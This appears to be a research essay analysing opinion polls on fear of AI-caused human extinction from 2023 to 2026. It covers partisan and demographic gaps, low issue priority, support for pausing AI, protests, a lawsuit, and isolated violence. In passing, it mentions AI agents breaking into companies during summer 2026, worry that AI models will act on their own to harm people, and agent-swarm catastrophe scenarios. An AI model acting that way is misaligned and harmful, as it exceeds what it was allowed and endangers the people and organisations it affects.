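Because wording matters so much, only repeating the same question can show whether opinion has changed. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on AI is rare and that most surveys are snapshots. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is an exception. In spring 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned. The figure was 43% that November (YouGov 2023) and 45% in spring 2026. The share who were very concerned was 18% every time.

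During those three years a book about extinction became a bestseller, a video about *AI 2027* passed 10 million views, and hundreds of experts signed public warnings. Yet YouGov's polls showed no overall increase in concern about extinction by April 2026. The warnings may have frightened some people while daily use of chatbots reassured others, or most people may never have come across the warnings.

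Repeated poll questions have detected changes in Americans' other views about AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

The picture had changed by September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*:

| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | September 2026 |
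|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Each poll includes far fewer liberals than adults overall, so the results for liberals vary more by chance. If each survey had included about 300 liberals, with weights like those of spring 2026, chance alone would rarely have produced a change of more than about 10 points, so the 19-point rise is almost certainly real.

The reason is less clear. Liberals may have found the warnings more convincing, or they may have turned against AI in general as its makers grew richer and Trump embraced the industry. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that people's daily worry about AI correlated more strongly with expecting it to do net harm than with expecting extinction. People who dislike AI for other reasons may express that dislike when a pollster asks about human extinction.

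### Whether September 2026 changed minds

The two readings were taken three years apart, so they can't show whether liberals became more concerned before or after Coxon's resignation and the uproar that followed. In the spring survey, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned, a difference well within the margin of error. The wide political gap may therefore have opened over the summer, when AI agents were breaking into companies, or in September. But "liberal" and "Democrat" are different groups, and liberals could already have been much more concerned than other Democrats in the spring.

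Several pollsters asked about AI that month. Public First's interviews began five days after Coxon resigned and ended the day after Trump called the fear a hoax. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. These polls measured opinion after the warnings, but without answers to the same questions from August, they can't show what effect the warnings had.

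Quinnipiac repeated one question from March, about whether people expected AI to do more harm or good in their daily lives. At the end of September, 53% of Americans expected more harm and 34% expected more good, which Quinnipiac reports had hardly changed since March. A month of headlines about extinction therefore seems not to have changed how people expected AI to affect their daily lives. Fear of extinction could still have risen a lot, since a person may enjoy using a chatbot at work and also worry about what its successors will do.

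Comparing polls from different organisations can misleadingly suggest that the warnings backfired. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC put the figure at 64%, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The two polls used different samples and methods, so the 7-point difference is not evidence that anyone became calmer.

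YouGov polled Britons about AI in the week of the warnings and published the results as *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The increase is consistent with the news having had an effect, but worry about AI's impact includes concerns about jobs and much else besides extinction.

The best test would have been to ask the same people YouGov's extinction question in August and again in late September. Even that would not separate the effects of Coxon's warning, Amodei's essay and Trump's reply, which all came within a week. On present evidence, the events of September probably made some Americans, mainly on the left, more afraid of extinction, but the size of the effect is unknown.

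### Party, age and sex

Which party looks more worried depends on how the question is asked. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, Democrats were slightly more concerned than Republicans, and both were more concerned than independents, 38% of whom were concerned. Independents were also the most likely to be unsure. But in August 2025, when YouGov asked people to choose up to three causes of extinction, 18% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12% of Democrats.

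That 6-point difference could be chance, but Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in 2023, when 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats thought AI was the most likely cause. This is probably because fewer Republicans chose climate change, which left them more choices for AI. In the 2025 survey, 12% of Republicans named climate change as one of their three choices, compared with 56% of Democrats. Rethink Priorities suspected the same explanation in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform were the most likely to name AI and much less likely than others to name climate change.

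Party differences seemed larger in September 2026 than in May, but the questions asked were too different to prove that the gap grew. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports a survey from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious. In May, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was only 9 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

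Public First found that 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, although Trump had dismissed the danger. YouGov's figures for conservatives had barely changed since 2023. Warnings about AI and Trump's dismissals may have cancelled each other out, or conservatives may have ignored both.

Young people find extinction from AI more believable than older people do, but they are no more concerned about it. In August 2025, 21% of Americans under 30 put AI among the most likely causes of extinction, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. Older people were also more doubtful in 2023 that AI would ever become more intelligent than humans. Yet in the spring 2026 survey, 43% of people under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, as were 44% of the oldest group. Older people may worry about extinction from AI even though they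 think it unlikely.

Women are more pessimistic than men about AI in general. In spring 2026, 23% of American women expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 39% of men. But 46% of women and 45% of men were concerned about AI ending humanity, so concern about extinction doesn't seem to explain why women are more negative about AI. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that women were more likely than men to support a pause in AI development, although they were less likely to believe that AI would surpass human intelligence.

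Among Americans without a degree, 22% were unsure whether they were concerned about extinction, compared with 10% of graduates. Graduates were more likely to be "not at all concerned" (21% compared with 13%). A pollster who leaves out the "not sure" option therefore forces an answer mostly from people with less education, who may have had the fewest chances to hear the argument.

### Outside the United States

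The unprompted question gives the closest comparison between countries. The Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans and Dutch people to name three likely causes of extinction by 2100, and about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI. The British figure was 9%. The American and Dutch samples were small, and the surveys took place about a year and a half apart, so the results don't justify ranking the countries. They suggest that roughly one person in ten in each country thought of AI as a likely cause of extinction. When people chose from a list of causes, the British and American results were also similar, with 17% choosing AI in Britain in 2023 and 16% in America in 2025.

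In Britain, far fewer people listed AI than listed dangers that have been familiar for decades, such as climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), and asteroids and other dangers from space (25%).

Surveys that cover more countries mostly ask about AI in general. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Japan and Nigeria. Just over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. These respondents could have been thinking of jobs, deepfakes or extinction. GZERO adds that Public First has no connection with the campaign group Public First Action.

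Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey of nine European countries. Men were more positive about AI than women in all nine, as in America. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of people were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know what to think. With so many people undecided, a European poll that asked about extinction without a "don't know" option would collect many opinions that people had formed on the spot.

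GovAI's review *What does the public think about AI* finds that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in Britain and the United States. This doesn't mean they think extinction is less likely. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has reason both to hope for more from it and to fear it more, and a question about general optimism records only the balance. To find out whether people in China or India believe the extinction-risk argument, pollsters would have to ask them the same question they ask Americans, with the same time frame and answer choices, and carefully translate words such as "concerned" and "moderate".

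## From belief to priorities, votes and protest

Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters about AI. Jain reported that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that highly. The Argument's headline said these people "don't care", but they would include a voter who cares a great deal about AI and ranks it third, after the cost of living and health care.

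The same figures show that the belief has little effect on people's priorities. If 27% expect extinction and 25% expect it without making AI a priority, about 2% expect it and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who expect extinction, compared with between 5% and 6% of those who don't (4% out of the remaining 73%). Rounding could have created this small gap or hidden a slightly larger one, but voters who expect extinction are at most a few points more likely to rank AI highly. Most of the people who rank it highly don't expect extinction, so they must have other reasons, such as jobs.

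### How the question changes the ranking

AI's place in the ranking depends on how many issues people can choose. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks a question that Americans answer every month in their own words. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), likely voters in competitive congressional districts picked one priority for Congress from a list. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which people could name several issues that mattered to their vote. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* describes a poll about what presidential candidates should offer in 2028.

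| Task | Source, date and sample | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country's most important problem | Gallup, April to October 2026 | 1% or less every month |
| Choose one top priority for Congress | Navigator Research, May 2026, 1,500 likely voters | 1% |
| Choose two top issues | Jain, May–June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | 6% |
| Name the issues most important to your vote | EconoTimes, October 2026, 1,119 adults | 35% |
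| Say whether 2028 candidates need a clear plan for AI rules and jobs | Harbath, early 2026, voters | 81% called it essential or important |

The 81% and the 1% are compatible, because a voter can want a candidate to have a plan for AI without putting AI ahead of every other issue. Even the 35% is small compared with other results from the same survey, in which 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living and 64% the war with Iran.

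Gallup's monthly question is the closest thing to a follow-up to The Argument's poll, though its nearest category, "advancement of computers/technology", includes more than AI. No more than 1% of Americans named that category during the summer's break-ins, and the share did not rise after September's warnings. In October, 26% named the government as the main problem and 17% named the cost of living. Yet YouGov found in September that liberals had become much more concerned about AI ending humanity than they were in 2023, so concern can evidently rise a lot without changing what people consider most important.

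Senior congressional staff seem to know that AI is a low priority for voters. In the spring, only 6% of those surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) included AI or data centres among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in the midterm elections, while 93% included the cost of living.

### Why a likely catastrophe may not seem urgent

Many people may hold the belief too loosely for it to affect their other opinions. Someone who firmly expected AI to kill everyone would have a strong reason to move it up their list of priorities, but most of the voters The Argument polled did not. The share of people who say extinction is likely also varies greatly between pollsters. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* warns that multiple-choice questions reduce people's contradictions and mixed feelings to a single data point. Slingshot has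 a commercial interest in this view, because it sells polls in which people can talk at any length, but the warning is reasonable. A person who ticks "likely" may only mean that she has heard scientists say so and can't think why they would be wrong.

Loosely held belief can't explain everything, because many people say they are seriously worried. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of late September 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but almost none of them can have named that threat to Gallup a few weeks later.

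The danger may also seem too far away. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, more than half of the people who thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years did not think it that likely within ten. They could sensibly ignore it when electing a Congress for two years.

The September warnings were a rough test of this explanation, because they gave much earlier dates. Hubinger's estimate covered the next decade. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Coxon told the BBC that catastrophe could come in two years in the worst case, and that one scenario involving swarms of AI agents could take only six months to a year. If the main obstacle were that the danger seemed far off, more people should have named AI as the country's main problem in October. They didn't, though many may not have heard Coxon's dates or believed them.

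A sense of powerlessness might matter too. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough. Someone who thinks both parties are failing can't easily use a vote to slow AI down. But people readily name problems they can't fix, such as the government, which 26% named. Powerlessness therefore better explains why worried people don't act than why they rank AI so low.

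The evidence is stronger that people rank problems by what they experience. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), a study of 107 countries and areas, found that daily experiences and perceptions shape national concerns more than outside indicators alone do. Most Americans have yet to feel threatened by AI in their own lives. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, though that was up seven points from a year earlier.

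Data centres are a useful comparison because people can see them and may have to pay for them. In October, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress. Quinnipiac found that 72% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their own community. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor who works on the Quinnipiac poll, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". Voters polled by The Argument followed a similar pattern on automation. They opposed banning it in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

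Jain expects opinion to move quickly once people feel AI's effects. He compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis will make AI a priority. The summer's break-ins were a crisis for some companies, but they didn't empty anyone's bank account or cut off anyone's power, which may be why Gallup's figure didn't change.

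People may also be more tolerant of a technology that helps them. Harbath reports that 53% of American voters use an AI tool at least once a week. In the October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov survey where 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can consistently use a chatbot to write an email and fear what its successors might do, though SmarterArticles emphasizes the contrast. Most Americans also expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so gratitude can't be a large part of the explanation. A better test would compare how highly frequent users and non-users rank AI as a priority, among people who think extinction equally likely.

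This evidence suggests that people rank extinction from AI low mainly because it competes with problems they already feel, and because many of them believe in the risk only weakly. Distance in time probably adds to both, since people can easily agree that a danger decades away is real and still put off dealing with it.

### Support for slowing, pausing and regulating

People who don't make AI a priority may still want strict rules for it. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and found that 91% thought it important for the United States to set guardrails for AI. The survey also gave four options for what American companies should do. 47% wanted them to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. About a week earlier, CBS News had also found that more people wanted to slow AI than to stop it.

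Public First's poll for Politico, taken from 13 to 15 September, found more support for a pause, with 48% agreeing that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development, and 31% wanting them to carry on. One likely reason the figure is higher than Quinnipiac's 30% is that Quinnipiac also offered "slow down", which suits people who are worried but still want better medicines. The phrase "good enough" also implies that people would give up little by stopping now.

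Much of this support existed before the September warnings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February, before Coxon's resignation, and 16% were unsure. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports almost the same share in the October AP-NORC survey.

Mentioning a drawback seems to reduce support only slightly, at least when the drawback is slower progress. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. But 77% of the same sample wanted companies to slow down or stop, so most of them would hardly have seen slower development as a drawback. Asking about higher prices, lost investment or a delayed cancer treatment would be a much harder test of support.

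Competition from China is the drawback of slowing AI development that politicians mention most. Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would take the lead. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while the Associated Press reports that slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. So at least three in ten rated control, but not competition, as highly important. The others who valued control may have valued both, and the survey didn't make them choose. To measure how the China argument affects support for a pause, a pollster would have to tell a random half of the sample that a pause could let China catch up, then compare support in the two halves.

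People who support a drastic policy can also disagree about what it involves. The Argument found that voters would back a universal basic income if AI caused some of the widespread problems people fear. Its editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that the answer depends on whether people imagine $15,000 a year or $50,000. Similarly, a "pause" could mean six months without larger models, or the decades-long worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, with inspectors counting computer chips. Mousicos reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence, but they may have had very different ideas of how a government would stop it.

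### What people have done

On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London, from OpenAI's office past those of Google DeepMind and Meta. The campaign groups PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised the march, which PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest ever held. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said "every protest we hold is bigger than the last".

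If Londoners resemble the British adults whom Rethink Priorities surveyed in 2024, several hundred thousand of them would name AI among the likeliest causes of human extinction. Fewer than one in a thousand of those people joined the march, even if every marcher came because of extinction. But most people who hold a political opinion never march for it, and the march took place six months before extinction dominated the news. SmarterArticles therefore goes too far in treating the low turnout as evidence that the belief has no effect on the people who hold it.

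Protests after September don't yet look very different. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows people holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, and the caption calls them "a small group". A mass movement would probably have drawn a larger crowd, though one hearing can't represent the whole country.

Easier actions attract many more people. The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement had more than 400 signatures for each person who marched in London, and Siliconversations' video alone led to about 2,000 emails to politicians. Membership figures are less informative than they seem, because anyone can join PauseAI's online chat server without paying or doing anything else.

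A few people have made much larger sacrifices. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi, who makes the TikTok clips about AI, did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi was already a campaigner and had not simply heard a warning and decided to act, so his case shows how hard it is to count the public's response.

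### Bills, a lawsuit and an election

Politicians and organisations have started most of the largest efforts to stop superintelligence, though these can look like a public uprising. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 that they would propose a ban on superintelligence and a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. They modelled the penalties on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. The announcement came five days before Coxon resigned, but by the time they formally presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, his resignation had made it look like a response to public alarm. The break-ins of the summer may have influenced them, and the later alarm probably won them more attention.

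Other politicians reacted once the alarm had spread. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" until the government had rules in place, including mandatory safeguards and testing. He said this the same week as Trump's dismissals, so he may have been responding to voters, the president or both.

On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer rights group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. A few groups with lawyers and money can sue without wide support, so the lawsuit is little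 evidence of how many people support it, though if it succeeds it could have more effect than a march of 300 people.

Campaigners also commission polls to persuade legislators that the public is on their side. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reported in January that 55% of voters in closely fought Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its growth. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that this was "why we need AI legislation now". A legislator could reasonably conclude that a law would be popular, but Navigator Research's 1% gives her little reason to expect voters to punish her for failing to pass one.

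AI was more visible in the midterm campaign than one might expect from that figure, partly because organisations paid to make it visible. Leading the Future, a political group backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Both sides could spend heavily on candidates without making AI the main subject of their advertisements.

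Public pressure was clearest on data centres, which became a prominent issue in several major election races. Residents who oppose a data centre know where it will stand and whom to blame, and a local official can refuse permission. Some of them may also fear extinction, but higher electricity bills are enough to make people object.

Before the vote on 3 November, other issues still came first. Eighty-four percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*), and the economy, health care and the Iran war led the list in another survey (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). AI could still have influenced some votes indirectly, since 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling it. But few people thought either party had an advantage on AI, so it is hard to say which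 candidates the fear of it would have helped. Voters who did choose a candidate because of AI might have been thinking of their jobs, their electricity bills or their children's survival.

### Distress, threats and violence

Most evidence of personal distress comes from individual stories. Coxon told the BBC that people building AI were "genuinely frightened" and that some colleagues had looked at property in the countryside. Forbes reported in 2025 on Alice Blair, a student who left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared AI might kill her before she could graduate. She went to work for the Center for AI Safety.

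Such stories can't show how common serious distress is. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, few Americans worried a lot about AI in their daily lives, even counting every kind of harm. Surveys also can't show whether the extinction-risk argument made people anxious or gave already anxious people something new to fear. To find out, doctors or researchers would have to follow people from before they came across the argument until after.

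Threats and violence are much rarer but better documented. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside because of a suspected threat from a former member of the protest group Stop AI. The group said that he had attacked another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had warned the police about him.

In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was injured. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man and said he was carrying a document about humanity's coming extinction by AI. He had joined PauseAI's chat server, and the group condemned the attack. His lawyer said he had been in a mental-health crisis.

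If the prosecutors are right, fear of extinction helped this man choose his target. That would tie the fear to the violence much more closely than in the case of the alleged murder cult that *The Spectator* connects with Yudkowsky's readers. The cult's members had strong views about AI, but the killings that prosecutors attribute to them include those of a landlord and a border agent, who had nothing to do with building AI.

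Even a close link in one case doesn't make the belief a useful predictor of violence. If 27% of registered voters think extinction likely, tens of millions of Americans hold that view, and almost none of them act on it violently. Warnings could still push a very small number of already unstable people toward violence, especially if they hear that a few named executives are about to kill everyone. Campaigners can reduce that danger by explaining that the AI race involves many companies and governments, so an attack on one executive would not stop it.
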